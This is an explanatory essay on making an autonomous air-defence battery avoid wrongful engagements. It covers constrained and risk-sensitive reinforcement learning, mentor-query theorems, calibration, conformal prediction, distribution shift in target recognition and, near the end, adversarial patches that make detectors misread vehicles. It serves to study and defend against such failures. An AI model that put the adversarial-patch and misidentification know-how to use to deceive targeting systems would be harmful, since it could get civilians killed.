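Discounting is a less obvious problem. The standard formulation multiplies a cost that occurs *t* steps in the future by γ^*t*, where γ is slightly below 1 (0.99 in the HASARD experiments). If each track in a campaign were one step, destroying an airliner on the thousandth track would count only 0.00004 times as much as destroying one on the first. Discounting may be reasonable for fuel, but for a high-regret action engineers should drop the discount or treat each track as a separate episode.

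### A budget of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that *d* should be zero when any violation is a catastrophe. They object that researchers usually allow a positive cost, such as 25 in the popular Safety Gymnasium tests, even though no catastrophic failure is acceptable. Since costs can't be negative, an average cost of zero means the probability of any violation is also zero.

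With *d* = 0, the update above can never lower λ, because *J*꜀(π) is never negative. Each violation during training permanently raises the penalty, and eventually the best policy may be to do nothing. According to Wagner and colleagues, methods of this type become either unsafe or so cautious that they fail at the task, depending on how engineers tune them.

The paper also gives a small example of how a learner can become stuck. To earn its reward, an agent has to pass through a state in which one action is safe and another is not. Early in training, it sometimes picks the unsafe one. An algorithm that always reduces violations as much as possible then teaches the agent to avoid that state altogether, so it never learns to choose correctly there. A battery trained this way could learn never to ready its launchers instead of learning which aircraft to spare.

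Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available reduction in cost, so the rest of the update can go towards learning the right action. They prove that, if a zero-cost policy exists, an idealised version converges to zero cost and to the highest reward possible at that cost. The proof covers only a finite number of situations, whereas radar tracks vary continuously, and convergence describes what happens after unlimited training. For the practical version, they prove only that a small enough update reduces the cost, and that it doesn't lower the reward if reducing the cost doesn't conflict with increasing the reward. They describe the method's safety in their experiments as high, which is not specific enough for a battery facing 100,000 tracks.

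Other recent results are worse. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tested three widely used constrained methods on a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 25. All three stayed within the limit on the easiest level but exceeded it on both harder levels, where they also earned almost no reward. One reached an average cost of 133. The paper attributes the failures to the methods reacting to costs only after they occur, which is too late for hazards that a driver has to anticipate. However, each run lasted only a million steps, so longer training might have helped.

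### The HASARD results

One HASARD test, Collateral Damage, closely resembles the battery's problem. A stationary agent fires rockets at fast, distant enemies and must not hit the neutral characters moving among them. The rockets take time to arrive and explode over a wide area. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys, and each neutral it kills counts against a budget of five per episode. The easiest level has four enemies and four neutrals.

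Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, with five repetitions. They also ran a hard version of the test, in which a violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. The table shows averages for the easiest level. Cost scores in the hard version include an extra penalty for violations, so they are not counts of deaths.

| Training method | Soft: enemies destroyed | Soft: neutrals killed | Hard: reward | Hard: cost |
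| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety constraint | 78.6 | 41.1 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 68.7 | 24.0 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 29.1 | 5.6 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Multiplier with added damping | 43.3 | 5.03 | not reported | not reported |

Under the soft budget, the methods worked roughly as designed. The damped version, which also reacts to whether costs are rising or falling, killed about one neutral for every nine enemies. On the hardest level, with more neutrals and fewer enemies, it killed about one for every three. The budget permitted both ratios, though nobody would accept either from an air-defence battery.

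In the hard version, the Lagrangian agent nearly stopped destroying enemies, and its cost still did not reach zero. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the penalties incurred while exploring. An agent that has not yet learned to aim is punished for nearly every shot, so it stops shooting before it can improve.

The hard constraint worked in one of the six tests, Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to climb down a cave without hurting itself. The Lagrangian agent learned to take the stairs, reached the bottom, and earned more reward than under the soft budget. This is probably because each careful step down earned some reward, so the agent could make progress without taking risks. Air defence is more like Collateral Damage, since the battery can't stop an attacker without launching something.

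Newer methods keep to the budget better. Yu and colleagues report that in six of HASARD's eighteen combinations of test and difficulty, their agent scored higher than the human baseline while staying within budget, and in four of them it also had a lower average cost than the humans. This is progress at controlling the average, but the budget in Collateral Damage was still five, so an agent that killed five neutrals in every episode would have passed.

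### Looking at the worst outcomes

A battery that makes ten wrongful engagements in every campaign has the same average as one that makes none in nine campaigns and a hundred in the tenth. Risk-sensitive methods can distinguish the two because they take the whole distribution of outcomes into account. One common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. At the 90% level it covers the worst tenth of campaigns, so it equals 10 for the first battery and 100 for the second. Training that minimises CVaR would favour the first battery, so the measure is useful against clustered errors.

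It is less useful when the disaster is very rare. Suppose one campaign in 1,000 contains a single wrongful engagement and the others contain none. The worst 1% then consists of ten campaigns, nine of them faultless, so CVaR at the 99% level is only 0.1. At the 99.9% level it is 1, but the estimate now depends on one simulated campaign in every thousand, and the other 999 contribute almost nothing to it. (The simpler measure called value at risk, which is the loss that a given share of campaigns does not exceed, would be zero at the 99% level. It would miss the danger entirely.)

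The most extreme risk measure counts only the worst possible outcome. Any policy that ever fires could in principle hit an innocent aircraft, so the best policy under this measure never fires. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, similarly criticize risk-based methods because they don't guarantee that an agent avoids repeating a mistake unless their threshold is extreme, and then the agent earns very little reward.

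### Constraints on every step

The strictest approach requires every action to be safe, instead of limiting a total or average over many actions. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) gives each step a safety value that must never exceed a known limit. The function that produces these values is unknown, so the learner has to estimate it from noisy readings.

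An action can be safe now and still lead to a situation with no safe action. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step. It permits an action only if the limit holds in every situation that could follow and each of those situations also has a permitted action. For the battery, the critical moment might be the last second at which it can destroy its own missile in flight. Launching at an uncertain track is less dangerous before that moment, but the battery would still have to find out in time that the target was an airliner.

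Shi and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − *p*, the algorithm satisfies the constraint at every step of every episode, including while it is still learning. Engineers can choose *p* as small as they like, although a smaller value makes the algorithm more cautious. None of the methods above comes close to this guarantee. The assumptions behind it are demanding, however:

- **A policy already known to be safe.** The learner needs one to get through its first episode. The battery has one, in a narrow sense, because a battery that never fires never shoots down an airliner.
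- **A complete list of what could follow each action.** The learner may be ignorant of the odds but not of the possibilities. The battery's engineers can't supply this list, since whether a given launch could kill civilians is exactly what they don't know.
- **A graded measure of safety.** After each step the learner gets a noisy reading of how close it came to the limit. A launch at the wrong aircraft gives no such warning, and a launch at the right one may have been luck.
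- **Intermediate actions.** The learner moves gradually from the action it knows to be safe towards a more rewarding one. A car can brake slightly later each time, but a battery can't launch a tenth of a missile.
- **Simple structure.** Probabilities and safety values must be linear functions of features that the engineers know in advance, and similar actions must have similar effects.

Several of these requirements are unavoidable. For example, Shi and colleagues show that without the list of possible outcomes, no algorithm can stay safe and also learn to perform well. They also prove that any safe learner must give up at least a certain amount of reward. Part of this loss grows with the inverse square of the margin between the limit and the known safe policy, so halving the margin makes that part four times larger.

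Researchers are also trying to enforce per-step constraints with neural networks, which don't need linear structure. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, 2026) separates situations in which the system can still avoid a violation from those in which it can't. The system seeks reward in the first group and tries to recover in the second. But a learned component judges which actions keep the system in the first group. If that component was not trained on any examples of an airliner in distress, it may classify firing on one as acceptable.

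Readers should check when a claimed guarantee begins. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a theorem that the learner commits no violations after an initial estimation phase, but its policies may be unsafe during that phase. The total harm is bounded however long the system runs, which is a strong result for most purposes. For an air-defense battery, though, harm during the estimation phase could include shooting down an airliner.

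### Learning without trying the catastrophe

That theorem illustrates a deeper problem, which is how a learner can find out that an action is catastrophic without taking it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner has no way to tell them apart beforehand, so no algorithm can be sure of choosing well. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or that somebody resets it after each episode, but neither assumption holds when an error destroys an airliner.

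Shperberg and colleagues designed agents that record each catastrophic combination of situation and action in a table and never repeat it. A fleet can share the table, so that no agent repeats another's mistake. But the table can't prevent the first catastrophe, and it works only if situations recur exactly. No two radar tracks are identical, so an entry recording that a battery shot down one airliner would not stop it from firing on the next. They suggest a learned version that generalises to similar cases, but note that it could let an agent repeat a mistake.

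Another idea is to train only on good behaviour. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) tested this on two models that control robot arms. It set position limits at the smallest and largest values in the training data, so every demonstration obeyed them. When the trained models performed the same tasks under familiar conditions, one stayed within the limits on an average of 51% of steps and the other on 23%. The test was severe because the limits lay at the edge of the data, so even the smallest overshoot counted as a violation. Even so, it shows that a system can train only on examples that obey a limit and still not learn where the limit is. A battery trained on records of correct engagements would have the same weakness, because those records include no wrongful engagements to mark the boundary.

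When the training records contain no violations, a written rule could supply the missing information. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies learning from such records together with a description of the safety constraint in ordinary language. The battery could be trained this way with a rule like "do not fire on civilian aircraft," but it would still have to identify which radar returns the rule applies to.

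### Simulation and its gap from reality

Most developers let the system make its mistakes in a simulator. Wagner and colleagues state that they assume this and that safety during training is outside their scope. A simulated battery can shoot down a million airliners, and the system can learn from each mistake. Engineers can also make rare events common, for example by exposing the system to more than 200 attackers per campaign.

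That last advantage can also make the system overestimate the chance that a track is hostile. Suppose half of the simulated tracks are hostile, and a certain radar pattern is 1,000 times as common among hostile aircraft as among innocent ones. In the simulator, a track with this pattern is hostile with a probability of 0.999, enough to pass the threshold for a penalty of 1,000. In the real campaign, only one track in 500 is hostile, so the probability for a track with the same pattern is about 0.67. A battery trained in the simulator would still fire, and about one time in three it would hit an innocent aircraft. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real share of hostile aircraft, but that share may change overnight.

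Errors in how the simulator links events are harder to notice. In the earlier example, two or three civilian aircraft per campaign got past all three written conditions if failures were independent, and about 250 did if half of the transponder failures happened in emergencies. Suppose the simulator assumes independence but the true number is 250, and 100 of the 200 attackers look just like these aircraft. The probability that such a track is hostile would be about 0.98 in the simulator and about 0.29 in reality. A battery trained with a penalty of 30 would fire on all 350 such tracks, 250 of them civilian. With a penalty of 1,000, it would fire on none of them, sparing the civilians but letting all 100 attackers through.

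Engineers try to close the gap through domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings widely during training. They might change the radar noise, the weather and the failure rates between runs, so that reality looks like one more variation. This works for things that somebody thought to vary. It wouldn't have helped here unless an engineer had realised that an electrical fault can affect the transponder and the pilot's route together.

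The gap between simulation and reality is probably smaller for flying than for identification. Simulators reproduce aerodynamics well because the physics is known. They are much less able to model how a frightened airline crew behaves, or how an enemy will imitate one next month. Games are even less realistic. Tomilin and colleagues warn that an agent that excels in HASARD would be nowhere near ready for real driving or robotics, so their results are evidence about training methods rather than weapons.

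### Asking a mentor

A learner can also avoid trying an action by asking somebody who knows. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an agent faces a long series of decisions and can either act or query a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees how risky its own actions were. Each decision has a payoff μ, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

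μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

its chance of getting through all *T* rounds. This is the calculation that gave the battery a one-in-22,000 chance of a clean campaign at 0.9999 per decision.

The product makes success much harder to achieve. Learning theory usually requires only that the average error per decision shrink towards zero. An algorithm whose errors grow with the square root of the number of decisions meets that standard, but it would make about 316 errors on 100,000 tracks. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as *T* grows. They also want the share of decisions the agent refers to the mentor to approach zero.

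Their first theorem is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor about a share of its decisions that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most sections.

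An agent might face 100,000 decisions spread across 10,000 sections, with 1,000 queries available and a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 20,000 for each wrong guess. It has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong about half the time there, which produces roughly 45,000 slightly risky choices. A reviewer would see little wrong with any one of them, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in three.

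The agent can succeed if the problem has more structure. Plaut and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first is what they call local generalisation: if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the difference in risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm then handles each decision as follows:

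1. Choose one policy from a weighted collection of candidates and see what action it proposes.
2. Find the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that case is too different, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does and store the answer.
4. Otherwise take the proposed action.

The agent also asks the mentor at random moments, even when it doesn't need to, and lowers the weight of the candidates that disagreed with the mentor. These checks limit how often the agent makes mistakes, while the rule about similar cases limits the risk any one mistake carries. Together, they make the total added risk and the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

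In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to perform well, in environments where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent with the path the mentor would have taken from the same starting point, so an agent that blunders into a hopeless position gets no credit for making the best of it. They believe theirs is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreversible errors.

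### Whether a battlefield meets the conditions

These theorems address the right problem, and the 2024 paper lists autonomous weapons with a human operator as an application. But the battery does not meet most of the theorems' conditions.

The mentor has to be nearly always right, since the guarantee is only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application. In air defence the mentor would be an operator looking at the same radar data as the agent, like the crew of the *Vincennes*. The operator also has to be free to take the question and answer it before the missile arrives. The mentor's policy has to stay the same throughout the process, but commanders change the rules of engagement whenever the mission requires it.

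Local generalisation fails when an enemy imitates civilians. If an attacker copies an airliner's code, speed and route, the battery's data for the two aircraft can be almost identical, even though the right actions are opposite. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its situation completely, but radar cannot show who is in the cockpit.

The theorems also limit how the inputs may arise. One version requires them to be somewhat spread out, so that nobody can choose them precisely, but a capable enemy tries to do exactly that. The other version allows any inputs but requires a much simpler family of policies. Even the family of single cut-off rules, such as "fire if the track is closer than *x* kilometres" for every possible *x*, is too complex to qualify. Plaut and colleagues solved some cases of this kind in 2024, but not the general one.

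The 2025 paper's bound on the added risk also shrinks slowly as a campaign gets longer. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is proportional to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. If a track has ten measurements, such as position, speed and climb rate, reducing that term to 1% would take 10^44 decisions. The matching bound on queries is about 59,000 for the battery's 100,000 tracks, so the operator might have to judge more than half of them. A real system might do far better than these worst-case bounds, but its owners would then be relying on experience rather than the theorem. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect that starting with a set of existing examples would help considerably.

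The rule of asking when a case is unfamiliar seems the part of the design most worth keeping, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the proof. But it works only if the battery can detect that a track is unlike any it has encountered. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure unfamiliarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector.

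## Recognising the target, and holding fire when unsure

After its Patriots shot down two allied jets in 2003, the US Army restricted their automatic fire. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army's manual now allows a battery to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides when to fire. Engagements of ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, usually stay automatic. This rule might not have saved one of the two jets, a Tornado, because the Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery could still have fired on it automatically unless the operator had chosen manual mode.

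Every prohibition that names a kind of target relies on an earlier step to label the target correctly, and can fail if that label is wrong. People misidentify targets too. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

### Why rare attackers cause false alarms

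Suppose the battery's classifier detects 99% of hostile aircraft and misidentifies only 0.1% of the others as hostile. Over the campaign, it flags 198 of the 200 attackers and about 100 of the 99,800 friendly and civilian aircraft. If the battery fired on every flagged track, about a third of its engagements would be wrongful, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of all tracks.

As with the battery trained in a simulator, the reason is the base rate, the share of tracks that are hostile before anyone looks at the data. With one track in 500 hostile, the odds start at 1 to 499. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

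(1/499) × (0.99/0.001) ≈ 2.

So a flag makes the odds 990 times higher, but that only brings them to about two to one.

Real base rates can be worse. A Defense Science Board task force, cited by Brookings, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 war. The same classifier would probably have flagged all nine missiles and 41 aircraft, so more than four in five flags would have been wrong. The Army had also prepared its batteries for heavy missile attacks, which would have justified firing quickly, but they faced few missiles and many allied planes.

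A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is about ten thousand times too high for the 1% limit in the battery's specification. A second sensor could help a lot, because each independent flag multiplies the odds again. But two classifiers trained on the same recordings will probably misclassify the same airliner.

### Calibration

Engineers would like to use the classifier's probabilities to separate the 198 attackers from the 100 innocent aircraft. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, so that a share *p* of the tracks with a score of *p* really are hostile:

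P(hostile | score = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*.

To check this, engineers take tracks whose identity they know, group them by score, and compare the average score in each group with the share that were hostile. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |average score in group *b* − share hostile in group *b*|.

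This summary would be nearly useless for the battery. Suppose the system gives 100 tracks a score of 0.999 and only 95 of them are hostile. This dangerous error adds just 0.00005 to the ECE, because almost all of the other 99,900 tracks are in the lowest group and dominate the average. Reviewers should ask for the top group's figures separately, along with the number of tracks in that group.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that gave every track a probability of 0.002 would be perfectly calibrated for this campaign but couldn't tell one aircraft from another.

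Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern deep networks tend to be overconfident, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling removes much of the problem. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose that number using examples they kept out of training. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed that the correction works less well as new data become less like those examples. A calibration report is therefore evidence only about the conditions in which its data were collected.

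### How much recognition degrades in new conditions

The best public measurements of distribution shift concern vehicles and people in overhead imagery, not aircraft on an air-defence radar. They are still useful to the battery's engineers because they show how much performance can drop and how easily a good test score can hide the drop.

The most striking figures come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle. On held-back images from the two simple landscapes used in training, it was right 96.8% of the time. On factory, urban and woodland scenes it was right 22.8% of the time. (Guessing would score 2.5%.)

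The network did worse on new landscapes partly because it had learned to recognise the ground. Shaya blacked out the vehicles and trained a second network on what was left. It correctly identified the missing vehicle in 75.6% of images from the familiar landscapes, but in only 6.9% from the new ones. A third network, given only the vehicle and a small area around it, scored 30.8% on new scenes, better than the original. That is still poor, so the background accounts for only some of the loss.

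Researchers have known about this shortcut for two decades. The standard test in the field, MSTAR, contains radar images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99% on it. With the vehicle hidden, Shaya's network still scored 73.3%. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a system that relies heavily on the surrounding terrain. Switching to SARATR-X, a larger model trained on about 180,000 synthetic aperture radar images, didn't help. It relied on the background even more and scored 16.8% on the new scenes.

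Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Networks trained at one angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Averaged over all the combinations Shaya tried, accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Weather has less predictable effects. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. Three of them lost at most 11% of their recall (the share of people they find) in rain, but all of it in low light. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested cameras that watch for drones, a task closer to the battery's, and found that snow impaired detection most, followed by fog and then rain. A system that passes a test in rain may still detect nothing at dusk, so engineers have to test each condition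 separately.

Military equipment differs from what software trained on civilian pictures has learned to detect. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of such detectors on 3,316 unpublished video frames showing people, cars and armoured vehicles. The best detector scored 29.3% out of 100% on average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. On small objects seen from the air, none passed 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Some of this shortfall is harmless, because a detector lost marks for drawing a box around a tank but leaving out its gun barrel. But the test was easier than the real task, since the detectors only had to label objects as "person" or "vehicle", not identify whose vehicle it was.

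Finer distinctions are harder. According to *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), general-purpose detectors' performance fell most on a satellite dataset where they had to tell apart 37 kinds of vehicle, ship and building.

Extra training can recover some of the loss, but it can also make a detector worse in other conditions. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used image-generating models to make training data that resembled a new area, and improved precision by 4% to 23% over the original training. When Liezenga and colleagues gave one detector extra training on civilian drone footage, its score on images from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but its score on images from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. This is a reason to retest a detector in all other conditions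 after an update improves it in one.

### Passing uncertain tracks to somebody else

Since the battery will sometimes be unsure, it needs a rule for abstention. A sound procedure has four steps:

1. Collect tracks of known identity that resemble the expected campaign and that nobody used in training.
2. For each possible threshold, record the coverage, meaning the share of cases the system decides by itself, and the error rate among those cases.
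3. Choose a threshold that meets the error limit, then check it on a fresh set of tracks, because the best of many thresholds will look better than it is.
4. Decide who receives the remaining cases, how long they have, and what the system does if nobody answers.

The table applies this to the battery, using invented numbers and assuming a perfectly calibrated classifier. The classifier flags any track with at least a 0.1 probability of being an attacker, which again gives 198 attackers and 100 innocent aircraft. The battery fires by itself on tracks above the threshold in the first column and passes the other flagged tracks to an operator. Coverage is measured as a share of flagged tracks, because as a share of all 100,000 tracks it would be above 99% in every row and hide the differences between them.

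| Fires by itself at or above | Attackers engaged | Innocent aircraft engaged, on average | Tracks passed to operator | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 198 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 178 | 2 | 118 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 145 | 0.25 | 153 | 49% |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.05 | 198 | 34% |

The first increase in the threshold prevents 98 wrongful engagements and sends only 20 attackers to the operator. The next increase prevents fewer than two more wrongful engagements and sends another 33 attackers to the operator. Even in the last row, the average of 0.05 wrongful engagements per campaign is five times the 1% limit.

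The lower threshold deserves as much attention as the upper one, because the battery leaves every unflagged track alone without alerting an operator, and two of those tracks are attackers.

An operator could easily handle 118 cases spread evenly over a long campaign, but they will arrive in bursts, because one raid or one storm can make many tracks uncertain at once. The operator also needs information that the classifier didn't have, for example from civil air traffic control or from a fighter pilot who can fly close and look. According to Brookings, the crew that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

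Waiting is sometimes another option. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, recommends "tactical patience", which means moving a machine closer for a better look, even at greater risk of its destruction. This is a good policy for an uncrewed vehicle but less suitable for a battery above a city, where the people below would bear the risk. Against a ballistic missile, there may be no time to consult anyone, so abstaining means not firing.

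A design for submarine periscopes shows what a request for help might look like. In Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), software scores ships as military or civilian and displays a warning when neither score is strong enough to decide. This happens with a fishing boat in the paper's example. A heat map highlights the parts of the image that raised each score, so the operator can see that the "military" score came from the boat's harpoon. This is much more useful than a bare probability because it shows the operator what went wrong. The design is a concept with mocked-up screens, and the white paper doesn't test whether operators would make better decisions with it.

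### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides a guarantee that a threshold chosen by hand does not. It works with any classifier and produces a set of labels, rather than just one, that contains the true label with a chosen probability.

The engineer picks a tolerated error rate α and takes *n* calibration cases with known labels. Each case gets a score that measures how badly the classifier did on it:

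*s*ᵢ = 1 − (probability the classifier gave to the true label).

The engineer sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value *q*. For a new track *x*, the set contains every label the classifier finds plausible enough:

*C*(*x*) = {*y* : 1 − *p*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *q*}.

The guarantee is that the true label falls inside *C*(*x*) with a probability of at least 1 − α.

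For example, with 9,999 calibration tracks and α = 0.001, *q* is the 9,990th score. If *q* is 0.8, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.2. A track with a 0.97 probability of being hostile gets the set {hostile}, and the battery may engage it. A track with a 0.6 probability of being hostile gets both labels and goes to the operator. A worse classifier would still meet the guarantee, but it would produce more sets with both labels.

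The proof assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information. Recordings from last summer and tracks from this winter's offensive are not exchangeable. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version that makes the sets larger after each mistake and smaller after each success. This keeps the long-run error rate on target even when conditions change, but it requires feedback after each decision on whether the decision was right. If an air-defence battery gets that feedback by shooting down an airliner, the adjustment can only help protect later aircraft.

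The guarantee is also limited because it covers only the average error rate over all tracks. An error rate of 0.1% allows 100 errors in a campaign of 100,000 tracks, and all 100 could be airliners in distress. If no more than 0.2% of tracks are hostile, a system that labelled every track "not hostile" would satisfy a 0.2% guarantee and miss every attacker.

Engineers can partly fix this by computing a separate *q* for each class, using only calibration cases from that class. The guarantee then holds for hostile and innocent aircraft separately. But a 99.9% guarantee for innocent aircraft still allows 0.1% of them to lose the label "not hostile", the same false-alarm rate that led to 100 wrongly flagged aircraft at the start. Meeting the 1% limit would require lowering α to about one in ten million. That would take about ten million innocent calibration tracks, because α can't usefully be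 smaller than 1/(*n* + 1).

Engineers could also treat civil aircraft in distress as a separate class if they had about a thousand recordings of them, but they can't do this for a situation nobody has thought of. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee its error rate for every kind of input without either making assumptions about the data or producing prediction sets too large to be useful.

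### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Both thresholds and conformal sets assume that the classifier's probabilities are meaningful for the track being classified, so engineers also want a detector that flags tracks unlike the training data.

The simplest design flags an input as unfamiliar when the network's highest class probability is low. Others measure how far the input is from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or train several networks and check whether they disagree. Another builds a statistical model of the training data and flags inputs that are improbable under that model.

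All of them can fail. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs move far away from its training data, which defeats the simplest design. The same year, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that statistical models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to their training photographs.

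Shaya's radar study examines a military version of the problem. A recognition system's library of known vehicles usually has a few gaps. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and on ten more types at only one, then tested those ten at the angle missing from their training. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks recognised the ten types only 9.0% of the time. The figure was 22.4% when no type had training images at the second angle, so adding those images for the 30 types made the networks worse at recognising the other ten. The networks trained with the added images labelled 89.5% of the test images as one of the 30 types, more often than random guessing would have.

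Shaya concludes that a gap in the library leads to a confident identification of the wrong vehicle. The experiment counted labels, not confidence scores, so it doesn't prove that the networks were confident. A tester could still miss the danger, because the same networks recognised the 30 library types 68.6% of the time at that angle. The battery could have the same problem with an airliner type that appears in its training data only at cruising altitude. If one appears low over the city, the classifier may match it to whatever usually flies there.

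A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar tracks and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones would still send about 5,000 ordinary tracks to the operator in a campaign. If 250 aircraft were in emergencies, as in the earlier example, it would miss about 12 of them. The 95% figure would also apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers had chosen. Stadelmann and colleagues add that tools for measuring uncertainty take expertise and computing power, and that many existing products don't include them.

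Shaya suggests a rule that doesn't depend on the network. The radar's viewing angle is always known, so software can compare it with the nearest library entry for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The battery could do the same for altitude, range, weather and aircraft type. This is probably the most dependable check in the section for the gaps it covers, because ordinary software can run it and engineers can verify it, but it can't detect a difference that nobody records.

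Another approach is to monitor the incoming data as a whole. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares tools that do this for overhead imagery, measuring both whether they detect a shift and how long they take. The delay matters a great deal for high-regret actions, because if a monitor needs 50 unusual tracks before it raises an alarm, the battery will have decided how to respond to those 50 without a warning.

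### An opponent who looks for the failing case

So far the errors have been accidents. An enemy will look for them on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model fail. Given an input *x* with the true label *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model *f* as wrong as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to δ ∈ Δ.

Here *L* measures the size of the model's error and Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make. In a digital image, Δ might allow a change to every pixel that is too small for a person to notice, but thousands of these changes can add up if they all push the model's score in the same direction. In the physical world, Δ is more likely to be a printed patch stuck to a vehicle. Turek said at the 2024 CSIS event that such a sticker might make software misclassify a tank as a school bus (reported in DefenseScoop's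 *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024).

An enemy could want the battery to make either kind of error. It could hide an attacker to get a bomb through. It might gain even more by making an airliner look hostile, if it wants the defenders to be blamed for shooting the airliner down.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured the effect of a printed patch on software that detects cars from an overhead camera. Without the patch, an undefended detector gave each car an average confidence score of 0.83. With the patch on the car's roof, the score fell to 0.01. After ordinary extra training on images from the same street, the score for patched cars was 0.38, still below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. With the researchers' defence, it was 0.75.

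Their defence blacks out the background in some of the training images and puts random patches on the cars, which pushes the network to rely on the car itself. This fits with Shaya's finding that networks learn the ground, and suggests that correcting this would help against both accidents and enemy attacks. However, in digital tests against attackers who knew about the defence, the detector's average confidence fell to 0.62, and the most effective attack lowered it to 0.48. With motion blur and no patch, the defended detector's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended one.

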